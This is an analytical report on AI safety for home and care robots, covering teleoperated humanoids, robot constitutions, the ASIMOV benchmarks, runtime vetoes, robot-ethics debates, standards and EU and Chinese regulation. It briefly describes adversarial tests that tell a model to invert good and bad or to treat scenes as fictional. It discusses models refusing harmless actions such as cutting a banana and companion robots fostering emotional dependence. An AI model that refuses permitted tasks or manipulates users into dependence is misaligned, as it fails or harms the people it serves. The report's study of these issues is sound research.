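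1X promises early owners of its NEO robot only "basic autonomy". If NEO doesn't know a chore, owners can book an employee, called a 1X Expert, to guide it remotely. OODA Loop notes that the company hasn't specified which functions will work without help at launch. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* gives opening a door as an example of what NEO can do alone, and suggests that anything longer than 30 seconds is probably too much for it. A litigator's article on Mondaq puts NEO's autonomy at 60–70%, but gives no source and doesn't explain whether this is a share of tasks, minutes or movements.

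The robot's body is a limitation too. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes an early press trial in which NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and nearly fell while closing the dishwasher. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset was controlling every movement, so better judgement in the software wouldn't have helped. NEO has since gained touch-sensitive hands, but *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) finds that it still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) also reports that it "still needs help".

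Other makers are at a similar stage. Figure AI placed its Figure 03 humanoid in homes for early testing in late 2025, according to Mondaq. BGR reports that the Chinese company Unitree tells customers to expect remote operation for most tasks. According to eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*, 1X is still refining its robot's use for helping older or disabled people, where refusals and privacy matter most.

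Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day. They quote Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, who expects robots in daily life in five to ten years. For now, most of the evidence on how well a learned model would judge hard cases at home comes from tests outside the home.

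### Semantic safety and robot constitutions

A robot that takes open-ended requests has to avoid harms that depend on what things are and who is nearby. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) calls this semantic safety. For example, the robot mustn't put a soft toy on a hot stove or give peanuts to a guest with a nut allergy. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes such constraints as "innumerable", so no rule writer can list them all.

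Developers can guide a model in these cases with a robot constitution, a set of principles in ordinary language that they place before every request. The model then checks whether a proposed action violates it. A SLEEC rule refers to measures that the robot's software computes, whereas a constitution leaves the model to interpret the words. Sermanet and colleagues argue that a constitution is still better in some ways than the model's common sense alone, because people can read and edit it and it gives different models the same standard, including small ones that may have learned less about safety.

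One of the constitutions by Sermanet and colleagues has 64 lines. One line, "I should respect the privacy and property of others", clearly applies to the letters on the table, although whoever made the rule may never have thought of letters. But two other lines conflict when a woman falls and refuses help. Under one, the robot should not hesitate to activate emergency systems if a situation becomes unsafe. Under the other, it should obtain consent before performing any action. ALMI's designers had to settle this conflict themselves, whereas the constitution leaves it to the model. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that their constitutions may contain conflicts and leave detecting them to future work. The SLEEC checkers can't detect them because they need rules in a formal language.

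### The ASIMOV benchmark

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind released the ASIMOV benchmark in March 2025 to test semantic safety. One part starts from ordinary photographs of homes and offices from earlier robot research. The researchers used a model to propose a dangerous change, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator to make it. The model then generated a context, several good and bad instructions, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. For another part, they used the model to turn American hospital reports of injuries into short scenes. A third part consists of dilemmas, many of them from science fiction.

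The tested model has to classify each instruction as undesirable or not. People voted on the right answers for 1,140 of the 2,273 instructions in the evaluation set. The table shows how often Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with these human answers under several of the 339 constitutions the researchers compared. In the adversary test, the researchers told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey its constitution.

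| Constitution | Normal test | Adversary test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's Three Laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Two lines about a good person, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

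The amendments came from a language model, which invented a situation that would break a rule and then revised the rule to cover it. The revisions improved many of the generated constitutions but made Asimov's laws worse.

Sermanet and colleagues' main result, 84.3%, is an average of the two tests. In the normal test, which is closer to everyday use, the same constitution raised agreement by only 4.1 percentage points. Part of that gain may come from the wording, because a model with a constitution was asked whether an instruction violated it, while a model without one was asked whether the instruction was undesirable, which Sermanet and colleagues consider a more ambiguous question. The best score among 339 candidates tested on the same questions will also tend to overstate how good that candidate is.

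The best constitution is about 300,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel, but the two lines about a good person, at 929 characters, did slightly better in the normal test. This suggests that under ordinary conditions most of the judgement comes from the model's training. A long constitution helps mainly when something has corrupted the model, but few families would read one that long before agreeing to live under it. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review any constitution carefully before use, and don't intend theirs for uses that need safety guarantees.

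### Testing actions as well as descriptions

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, September 2025) presented a successor, ASIMOV-2.0. It contains 319 written scenes, 287 generated videos, and 164 images, each paired with a physical limit on the robot. Five people judged each written scene and video, and the researchers removed items on which the judges agreed too little.

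On the written scenes, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely type of injury 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse at judging the effect of an action, with a best score of 74%. Accuracy dropped from written scenes to video by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. The drop was smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may have had an advantage because it had helped to generate the benchmark. When asked for the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury, Gemini came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos.

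The images tested whether a model could apply a limit to what it saw. For example, the instructions might say that the robot can't lift anything over 20 kg, and the user would ask the model to point to the objects the robot could handle. The models pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Their worst errors concerned the shape and type of the robot's gripper.

Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on 200 more examples whose reasoning went through the objects one by one, and it broke fewer limits than any of the others. A model could avoid all violations by pointing at nothing, so they also checked that the training hadn't noticeably reduced its pointing accuracy. This is good evidence that engineers can reduce such errors with little extra training once they know the limit.

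The scores are a year old, and newer models probably do better. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2, the reasoning model released in July 2026, outperforms its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The new model can stop a humanoid when someone comes close and restart it once the area is clear. It identified how far a task had progressed, in steps of 20%, with 57.4% accuracy. When asked to find when something happened, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, it scored 91.3% and was off by 0.96 seconds on average. At a pouring rate of 50 ml a second, stopping that late would spill nearly 50 ml from a full cup.

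Hansen and Xu also tested how well the model directs real and simulated robots, and found that it consistently beat its predecessor. Another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when uncertain. Parada's announcement gives no scores for it and refers readers to a technical report.

### What a high score leaves open

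A model that agrees with people about 90% of written scenes would not necessarily help a robot act well in 90% of situations at home, because in a written scene somebody has already picked out the relevant facts. "A three-year-old has a pill in his mouth" is easy to judge, but a robot has to notice the pill while it is unloading the dishwasher, choose a useful response and carry it out in time. Accuracy falls from text to video and from scenes to actions, which suggests that these steps matter a great deal.

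Home robots may also have to use smaller models than the ones with the best scores, because a robot can't wait long for an answer. In September 2025, GPT-5 mini was 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at identifying the likely injury.

A model's usefulness also depends on the mix of situations the robot faces. Suppose a robot considers 500 actions a day, one of them harmful, and its model is right about 90% of harmful actions and 90% of harmless ones. It would block about 50 harmless actions a day and let a harmful one through every ten days on average. But the benchmark was designed to include cases near the boundary between safe and unsafe, and a model should make fewer mistakes about simple actions such as putting a plate in a cupboard. Its overall error rate in a home is therefore unknown, and could be much lower than on the test.

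Removing items on which raters disagree makes sense for injuries, since researchers learn little about the model from an ambiguous scene. But for ethical requirements, the disputed cases are often the ones designers need help with. A panel might agree that a child shouldn't swallow his grandmother's pill but disagree about whether the robot may tell the grandmother's daughter that her mother has refused it. A test without such cases can't show how a model would handle them. Even if the researchers had kept them, a majority vote would record which answer was more popular, and the grandmother could reasonably deny that this settles what happens to her medical information.

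In a live demonstration by Sermanet and colleagues, a model objected to cutting an egg because its constitution prohibited harming living things. They don't count this as a failure, since people disagree about using animals for food, and they suggest that groups amend constitutions to fit their own values. The model also objected to cutting a banana, which it mistakenly classed as too fragile to cut. A test of agreement with the majority would count both objections as errors if most people would cut the egg.

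### Hazards that no rule writer listed

The case of the child with the pill, which comes from a real hospital report, shows what a learned model can add. A designer writing rules for a medicine reminder would think about missed doses, refusals and perhaps double doses. A grandchild who finds the pill case isn't the robot's user, so none of those rules apply. A model trained on a great deal of human writing has probably encountered descriptions of many such accidents, and may recognise the danger without a rule.

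A learned model may also help with the broader frame problem, the difficulty of telling which facts are relevant. A model that receives the medicine list along with the video could connect a blood thinner with a knock on the head, because medical texts often mention them together. It might also recognise that a woman lying on a mat with headphones on is exercising. The fall rule as written will never make either inference, whereas a model might, though nobody can guarantee that it will in a particular case.

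When the alternative is no response at all, even an unreliable model may be worth having, provided that its false alarms don't cause more harm than it prevents by catching hazards. Trials in homes are needed to compare the two. A good result would show that the model often helps, but not that its answer to a particular refusal is right. It also wouldn't make the robot's next response predictable, as a consistent rule would, at least in the situations the rule covers.

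### A model that proposes and rules that veto

Engineers can combine the two approaches by letting the learned model propose an action and having separate software check it against a small set of verified rules and block it if necessary, as in runtime enforcement. Google DeepMind's robots use a related arrangement, in which R&D World describes conventional limits on force and collisions beneath the model's own judgement about unsafe instructions. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier.

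A veto of this kind depends only on what the robot is about to do, not why. A 30 kg robot moving at 1 metre per second has 15 joules of kinetic energy, and a limit of half that speed caps the energy at 3.75 joules, whether the robot is fetching tea or has misunderstood a request. The guarantee still holds after the maker retrains the model, because the proof does not depend on the model, whereas a benchmark score applies only to the version tested.

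The protection is much weaker when a requirement depends on what the objects are or what people believe.

| Requirement | What the veto has to detect | Does the guarantee survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Never push harder than a set force | Force at the joints | Yes, if the sensors work |
| Never enter the bedroom | The robot's position | Yes, if its position estimate is right |
| Never make a payment | A call to the payment function | Yes |
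| Never carry tea above 50 °C out of the kitchen | The temperature, and that the load is a drink | Only if something recognises the drink |
| Never throw away another person's letters | Who owns them | No |
| Never deceive the resident | What she will believe | No |

A robot makes the same movements when it drops a letter into a bin as when it drops in a wrapper. Limits on force and position would therefore let every wrongly discarded letter through, and the learned model would be the only protection. If two layers each missed one hazard in ten and their failures were independent, together they would miss one in a hundred. That calculation doesn't apply to the letters, because the physical layer would miss all of them.

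Vetoes also can't make the robot act. If the model fails to notice that a woman has collapsed, blocking actions won't make the robot call for help. That duty needs its own trigger, such as a fall detector connected to a verified rule, and designers can write triggers only for emergencies they have thought of. A veto that stops the robot whenever a person comes close is sensible for a humanoid in a warehouse, but it would prevent a care robot from helping anyone dress.

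Sermanet and colleagues propose giving the veto to a second learned model, an independent "safety brain" with its own constitution. This could cover the letters as well, but without the proof. They haven't built the full system, but they tested the checking step on seven dangerous commands to a self-driving car, such as driving into a pedestrian. Without a constitution or special prompting, the second model caught five. When prompted to reason step by step and to ignore claims that the scene was fictional, it caught all seven. Every command was dangerous, so a checker that blocked everything would also have scored 100%. The test didn't measure how often the checker would stop a car that was driving normally.

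The paper proposing *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for robots, similarly argues that passing the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark does not certify a whole system or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site. A care home would still have to decide which rooms the robot may work in, what it may do and which residents it may serve.

### Asking a person instead

When neither the rules nor the model settles a case, the robot can leave the decision to the user by asking her. Users soon tire of questions, so the robot has to choose when to ask. In the live demonstration, the model gave a violation score of 0% for cutting a banana and 92% for using the knife on a hand. A robot could act on low scores, refuse on high ones and ask about those in between. This works only if the model is uncertain when it is wrong. Jindal and colleagues cite research in which models became more overconfident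 about incorrect answers as they reasoned for longer.

The robot could also hand over to a remote operator, who can hear that a voice is slurred or see that a partner is standing too close. According to SMARTmania, NEO's owner books a session and gives the operator access by voice or phone, and lights on the robot's head change colour while the operator is in control. 1X promises to blur people in the picture and to let owners mark rooms that the robot may not enter.

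These measures protect privacy only in part. As SMARTmania points out, blurring faces doesn't hide the letters on the table, and a robot barred from the bathroom can't clean it. According to BGR, the operator can also hear through the robot's microphones, and so could overhear a guest talking about her divorce. People do accept cleaners and plumbers in their homes, but a guest can see a plumber and change the subject, whereas she may not know that a robot's operator is listening.

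Staffing would be a large cost. If 10,000 households each sent an operator three unfamiliar requests a day, and each request took two minutes, the operators would need 1,000 hours a day. That is 125 people working eight-hour shifts with no breaks or idle time. In practice it would take more, because requests would bunch together in the morning and evening. The operators would also need authority for their decisions. Unlike a nurse, an operator hired to help with laundry may have no medical training or duty of confidentiality, and has no more authority than the robot to decide what the daughter should know.

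Booked sessions cannot help a woman who has just fallen. A maker could let operators connect without an invitation after a fall, and keep enough of them on duty at night to answer within a minute or two. But a stranger could then switch on a camera in her home whenever the software registered a fall, including when she was only doing her breathing exercises.

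## Should robots be kept to defined tasks, and do standards and law keep them there?

A care home could avoid many of these problems by not giving robots the jobs that raise them. Robots would carry trays and disinfect rooms, and nurses would deal with refusals, secrets and family quarrels. Several critics of machine ethics, the field that tries to give machines moral reasoning, recommend something close to this.

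### Safe machines instead of moral ones

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, examine the usual reasons for building artificial moral agents, by which they mean robots that reason about moral questions beyond safety, without a person's input at the time. They conclude that these reasons support building safe robots and nothing more.

Machine ethicists often say that robots will inevitably enter hospitals and homes, where moral questions arise all the time. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work in such a place without anyone giving it a moral role. Trainers teach a therapy dog to be gentle with the residents of a care home, but nobody expects the dog to reason about ethics. Corti, a program that listens to emergency phone calls, warns the operator when a caller's breathing and speech suggest a heart attack, but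 the operator still makes the decisions.

Another common reason for building "moral" robots is that robots might hurt people. Lawnmowers, lifts and chainsaws can also hurt people, and we reduce the danger with blade guards, door sensors and limits on where they are used. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think a robot that only avoids causing injuries should be called safe rather than moral, because ethics also concerns rights, freedoms and competing ideas of a good life.

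Some machine ethicists argue that engineers can no longer predict what complex robots will do, so the robots need moral competence of their own. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where such robots work. The programmers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, couldn't predict its moves, but this did no harm because it could only play Go. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also find it inconsistent to say that robots need moral competence because they are unpredictable, and then promise that this competence will make people trust them. They say the public needs standards and certificates to trust the way companies develop robots.

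Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, had argued along similar lines in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013). He thinks machines should be safe and obey the law, not debate right and wrong. A machine that matched human moral behaviour would sometimes behave immorally, as people do, and he considers that unacceptable in something we design. His main concern is systems that might improve themselves beyond human control, and he challenges researchers to build systems that can prove their own safety. Such a proof can show that a household robot keeps to a speed limit, but it does not help decide how the robot should treat other people's letters.

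Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give the example of an elderly person who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. They use it to show that proper use is hard to tell from misuse, and that letting a robot judge would therefore be risky. But the example also reveals a weakness in their position, because a robot that can fetch wine has to either fetch it or refuse. If it always fetches the wine, it does no moral reasoning, but its designers have decided that the user's wishes outweigh her health. They can avoid that decision only by building a robot that doesn't carry drinks.

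In the other example, a woman who has been drinking tries to drive away from a violent partner, but the breathalyser in her car stops the engine from starting. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins present this as a warning against machines that prevent misuse. But the breathalyser does no moral reasoning. It is a simple safety device of the sort they recommend, and it works as its designers intended. Even a task as narrow as starting a car can have an exception that the designers missed or chose not to allow.

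### Keeping robots out of some roles

Given the limits of today's robots, Sharkey thinks keeping them out of roles that require moral competence is more responsible than continuing to try to build ethical ones. She still sees some value in the attempt, because people who try to program ethics learn more about it.

In her view, a decision requires moral competence when the situation is ambiguous, no single answer is correct, and the decision-maker has to understand the people involved. A robot needs moral competence to decide when to restrict a child, and a robot bartender might need it to decide who has had enough to drink. A cash machine doesn't need it to pay out the right amount, and an autopilot doesn't need it to land a plane.

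By this standard, Sharkey finds that much of the work described as ethical is about safety. She suggests saying that Winfield's robots, which keep others out of a hole, address safety concerns, and that the Andersons' systems deal with patient reminders. She cares about the wording because people who hear that a robot is ethical may forget that its makers and owners are responsible for what it does.

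"Patient reminders" seems too modest a description for a program that decides whether to press a patient who has refused treatment. That decision involves the kind of ambiguity that Sharkey associates with moral competence. So a defined task can still include moral decisions, provided that people make most of them in advance.

Some of the evidence Sharkey cited in 2017 is out of date. She pointed to robots' inability to understand ordinary spoken orders, but current models understand many of them and, in written scenes, recognise dangers that no rule mentions. Her argument about responsibility doesn't depend on how good the models are, so it has not weakened in the same way.

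She also doubts that researchers need to build a questionable robot to discover its limits. Nobody has to leave children with an unfeeling robot nanny for long periods to learn that they develop attachment problems. This is convincing for a robot that replaces a parent, but less so for one that reminds a resident to take her tablets three times a day. It isn't obvious whether the resident would feel helped or harassed, and researchers could find out with a careful trial.

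### How much of the dispute is about words?

The philosopher James Moor sorted machines into four kinds of ethical agent, and both sides use his categories.

| Category | What puts a machine in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its use has ethical consequences | A kettle that can burn someone's hand |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its design makes it behave acceptably, but it doesn't represent ethical principles | A cash machine that pays out the right amount |
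| Explicit ethical agent | It represents ethical considerations and acts on them | A program that weighs harm against autonomy |
| Full ethical agent | It also has consciousness, intentionality and free will | An adult human |

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, read van Wynsberghe and Robbins as saying that we should build only implicit ethical agents. Nobody objects to safe machines, and few people expect conscious ones soon, so the dispute is mainly about explicit agents. Formosa and Ryan divide these into agents that handle one domain and agents that could handle almost any moral situation.

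The two sides agree about what the machines do and disagree only about how to classify them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" is software that checks a military robot's actions against the laws of war. Formosa and Ryan treat it and MedEthEx as early, limited examples of moral agents. Sharkey suggests that the governor and Winfield's robots may be closer to the cash machine. She doubts that they can handle a variety of situations and justify their choices, which Moor expects of an explicit agent.

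Whether a robot is classed as an explicit or an implicit ethical agent can make little difference to how it behaves. MedEthEx is an explicit agent because it contains three duties and a principle. But a programmer could store its verdicts on all 18 possible cases in a table, delete the principle and have the robot look up the answer. The new version would be an implicit agent because it contains no ethical principles, yet it would treat every patient the same way.

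Formosa and Ryan's simplest example could change category just as easily. They imagine a self-driving car that, when a crash is unavoidable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and steers towards the fewest, because that maximises happiness and maximising happiness is right. They class it as an explicit agent. But if the reference to happiness were only a comment in the code, the programmer could delete it and the car would steer the same way.

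An explicit principle has practical advantages. An ethicist can read it and object to it, and the program can use it to explain a decision. It also answers a nineteenth case, for which the table has no row. That answer may be wrong, just as the Andersons' principle might give wrong answers outside its original dilemma. The dispute goes beyond wording when a robot meets a case that nobody has judged, because people then have to decide whether it should act on its own answer or leave the decision to someone else.

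Van Wynsberghe and Robbins propose a moratorium on selling robots claimed to have ethical reasoning skills. A company could comply by removing the claim from its advertisements and selling the same robot for the same household role. Removing the claim would help buyers who would otherwise trust the robot too much, but it wouldn't restrict what the robot does.

### Roles that come with moral decisions

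Formosa and Ryan think robots will need moral skills as they enter richer social settings. They want people to stop arguing for or against artificial moral agents in general and ask which ones suit which settings and purposes.

One reply to critics who say that nobody can define ethics in computational form is that programmers also struggled to write down how an expert plays Go, yet machines became experts. The comparison is limited because Go has rules that determine who won, so a program can learn from millions of results. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins make the same point about chess. There is no such result to show whether a robot was right to keep a mother's secret.

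Another objection is that people will never agree on which ethical theory to program. Formosa and Ryan answer that people agree on a great deal without sharing a theory. For example, every plausible theory forbids killing for fun, and medicine has principles with broad support. This is a good answer for a robot whose job stays within the area of agreement, so it supports giving robots defined tasks more than open-ended ones.

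Misselhorn's defence of moral machines in care starts from the premise that some jobs unavoidably involve moral choices. Her proposed care system monitors its user's health and sometimes has to choose between sending readings to a hospital and keeping them private. Programming it to always or never send them would still trade privacy against health. Designers can't remove this choice without removing the monitoring that makes the system useful.

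A strict list of tasks also has a drawback. Suppose, with invented figures, that a resident makes 50 requests a day and the robot's listed tasks cover 45 of them. A robot that declines everything else will refuse 1,825 requests a year. If one in a hundred of those refused requests would have raised a serious moral question, the robot avoids about 18 such cases a year but also refuses more than 1,800 harmless requests. That may be justified if one of the 18 involves her life savings. Designers can also reduce the refusals by adding the most common of these requests to the list, after analysing the hazards of each.

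The harm from limiting a robot to defined tasks depends on who else is available to help. In a care home with staff on duty, a resident whose unusual request is declined by the robot has only a short wait. A woman who lives alone and has nobody to ask at night may get no help at all. Sharkey accepts that robots can offer people things they would otherwise go without. Her recommendation is harder to defend where no person can realistically take over from the robot.

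### What the robot standards restrict

Standards could keep robots to defined tasks even if philosophers never agree. The obvious candidate is the second edition of ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. In June 2026 it was a final draft awaiting formal approval. It bases its requirements on the conditions of contact between robots and people, and adds information on functional safety, which concerns the control functions that people's safety depends on.

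The 2014 edition already requires that a robot's wrong decisions not create an unacceptable risk of harm. Designers can meet this requirement by making the decisions more reliable or by limiting their effects. A robot that fetches medicine could check the label twice, or it could carry only a locked box that a pharmacist has filled. The second method narrows the task, so the standard gives designers a reason to restrict what a robot does.

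Safety standards don't require makers to keep robots to defined tasks, because the safety work starts from whatever use the maker intends. The standards also hardly address a robot that wrongly texts a resident's daughter, since the message doesn't harm anyone's health.

Humanoids raise a further difficulty, because many of them can't stop safely. A wheeled robot usually becomes less dangerous when it cuts the power to its motors, but a two-legged one may fall over. If a 30 kg humanoid has its centre of mass 0.85 metres above the floor, a fall can release up to

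30 × 9.8 × 0.85 ≈ 250 joules,

which is more than 16 times the energy it has when moving at one metre per second. ISO is preparing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively. ISO plans to publish it in 2028, and it will apply only to industrial robots. Companies are already selling humanoids for homes, where a falling robot is more likely to land on a toddler than on a trained worker in safety boots.

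### "Defined task" in EU law

The EU's Machinery Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230), due to apply from January 2027, comes closer to requiring defined tasks than the robot standards do. For machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with varying levels of autonomy, it requires control systems that don't make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". People must be able to correct such a machine at any time to keep it safe. The maker must also assess foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended evolution. An independent body must assess any machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour that performs a safety function.

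How much this restricts a household robot depends on how narrow a defined task has to be, which the Regulation doesn't specify. "Carry tea from the kitchen to the armchair" is clearly narrow enough. If "help around the house" also qualifies, the rule hardly restricts a general helper. The limit on movement space is easier to apply, because a tester can mark a boundary on the floor and see whether the robot crosses it.

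The rule's scope is also unclear. The Regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. A robot that keeps learning from its household seems to qualify, but a maker that trains a model before sale and leaves it unchanged until the next update could argue that the model doesn't evolve, even though nobody can list what the robot will do. The Regulation also exempts some household appliances covered by other EU product laws, and a maker might claim this exemption for a robot that cooks and cleans.

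The Regulation covers psychological stress as well as injury. Makers must reduce the stress that operators face and address stress caused by interacting with the machine. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also tell people what it is going to do, and why, in a way they understand. This might help a resident who is frightened by a silent robot behind her chair. But stress is an unreliable sign that someone has been wronged, since the woman whose robot tells her that her heart tablet is a vitamin feels none.

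How two other EU laws apply to a product depends on its intended purpose, which the maker states. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as monitoring or treating a disease. This intention is judged from the label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation. The AI Act defines intended purpose similarly and includes the context and conditions of use. Providers of systems classed as high-risk under the Act must manage the risks of both the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

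A robot sold as a household organiser that reminds people about anything from bin day to tablets may not be a medical device. If the company advertises that the robot helps people with heart failure keep to their treatment, it probably is one, even if the manual says it isn't. Sales material counts, so a company can't easily describe a narrow purpose in the manual while advertising a broad one.

A robot's intended purpose determines which duties its maker has, but it doesn't stop the robot from doing other things. A resident can show the organiser robot her swollen ankle and ask whether she needs a doctor, and if the robot runs on a general-purpose model, it will probably answer. If many residents do this, the maker can foresee it. For a high-risk system, the maker would then have to reduce the risk, perhaps by having the robot decline such questions or put her through to a nurse. A care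 home that gives a robot a new purpose can also take on the provider's duties under the AI Act if the change makes the system high-risk. EU law can therefore make it expensive to widen a robot's role, but it doesn't list what the robot may do in a home.

### China's proposed ethics standard

China is considering binding rules on how humanoid robots treat people. On 2 December 2026, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a consultation on a plan to write a mandatory national standard for the ethical design of humanoids, with comments open from 3 to 9 December. The Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026) describes draft rules, but the standard had yet to be drafted. The ministry is also consulting on eight other mandatory standards for humanoids, including electrical and mechanical safety, according to 周 and 张 (2026) in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*,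 a report for the state news agency Xinhua.

The proposal contrasts with BS 8611, with which no manufacturer can claim compliance. The proposal would cover the robot's whole life, from research to recycling, and set out the duties of developers, manufacturers, operators, regulators and recyclers. A test laboratory could check some of its provisions, but others would give the tester no clear way to tell whether a robot had passed.

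| Proposed provision | What a tester could do | What would still need judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibly destroy the data on a scrapped robot | Try to recover them | Very little |
| Give each robot a unique identifier that nobody can alter | Try to alter it | Very little |
| Encrypt biometric data | Inspect the robot's storage | Very little |
| Delete data within a time limit | Search for them after the limit | How long the limit should be |
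| Let the user switch off the emotional mode with one touch | Switch it off in mid-conversation | Which behaviour counts as emotional |
| Keep reminding users that it is a robot | Record the reminders | How often they help |
| Get the user's confirmation before intimate contact | Withhold confirmation and see whether the robot touches her | Which contact is intimate, and whether she agreed freely |
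| Protect privacy automatically in private settings | Stage someone undressing | What counts as private |
| Limit excessive emotional companionship | Measure hours of use | How much is excessive, and for whom |
| Don't encourage emotional dependence | Search conversations for listed tactics | Whether the user has become dependent |

Even the testable provisions need more precise wording. Reports differ on how robots would have to remind users that they are machines. 周 and 张 report a continuous prompt from the moment the robot is on, and Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* similarly says that robots would have to identify themselves for as long as they are on. Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* describes a statement at every start, followed by periodic reminders. A permanent light on the robot's chest might satisfy the requirement for a continuous prompt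 but fail the one for a statement and periodic reminders. Somebody with dementia might not know what the light means, but might be upset to hear every half hour that her companion is a machine.

Some provisions could also conflict with care. A robot that switches off its camera whenever someone undresses protects their privacy, but it may miss a fall in the bathroom. The drafters could allow a sensor that detects falls without recording images. They would also have to reconcile deleting data with the proposal's requirement that people can trace responsibility afterwards. The EU's Machinery Regulation handles a similar conflict by requiring certain machines to record data about safety-related software decisions, with a retention period of one year.

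The proposal doesn't confine humanoids to defined tasks. 周 and 张 explain that humanoids are rapidly entering home companionship, elderly care and childcare, and that the industry lacks binding ethical rules for them. Sharkey would keep robots out of some of these roles, whereas the ministry would regulate how robots behave in them. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes the ministry's broader plan, which includes methods for grading what humanoids can do and standards for assessing their social impact. A regulator could use such grades to decide which jobs a robot may take, but Xinhua doesn't report any plan to do so.

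Industry has commercial reasons to move in the other direction. According to Global Times, Chinese companies made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, and an official expected more than 100,000 for the full year. In June, the Chinese company UBTech launched lifelike companions that can reproduce and recognise more than 20 emotional expressions and states. The premium versions cost around $137,000, according to Eastern Eye. A company selling emotional expression at that price has little reason to make customers less attached to its product.

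The ban on encouraging emotional dependence is the hardest provision to turn into a requirement. Drafters could make the part that concerns the robot's behaviour testable by listing prohibited tactics, such as telling the user it will be lonely if she leaves or discouraging her from seeing friends. A tester could then run 10,000 simulated conversations and search them for these tactics. But a model that has learned to keep people talking might use tactics that aren't on the list, such as always saving its most interesting question for when she gets up.

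The rest concerns what happens to the user, and hours of use are an unreliable measure of that. Eastern Eye reports that separate guidelines from China's science ministry discourage developers from designing robots to maximise the time people spend with them. That is a sensible aim for designers, but a daily limit would be the wrong test for many users. A widow might talk to her robot for three hours a day and, with its encouragement, start ringing her sister again. A man might use his for 20 minutes each evening and stop going to his chess club because the robot never beats him.

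A trial could compare people whose robots have the emotional mode with people whose robots don't, and record how often they see others and how they feel when the robot is away for repair. The researchers would still have to decide which changes were bad. Someone with no living relatives might depend on a robot and be better off than before, and she may not want a ministry to decide that she is too attached to it. The EU's AI Act avoids part of this problem by banning manipulative techniques only when they distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Regulators then have to decide when loneliness or a lost friendship counts as significant harm.

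The one-touch switch is meant to leave such decisions to the user. It is easy to test and cheap to build, and it will help people who find the robot's affection irritating. But a man who has given up his chess club for the robot is unlikely to press it. His daughter might press it for him, and he would lose his evening companion because of a decision he didn't make.
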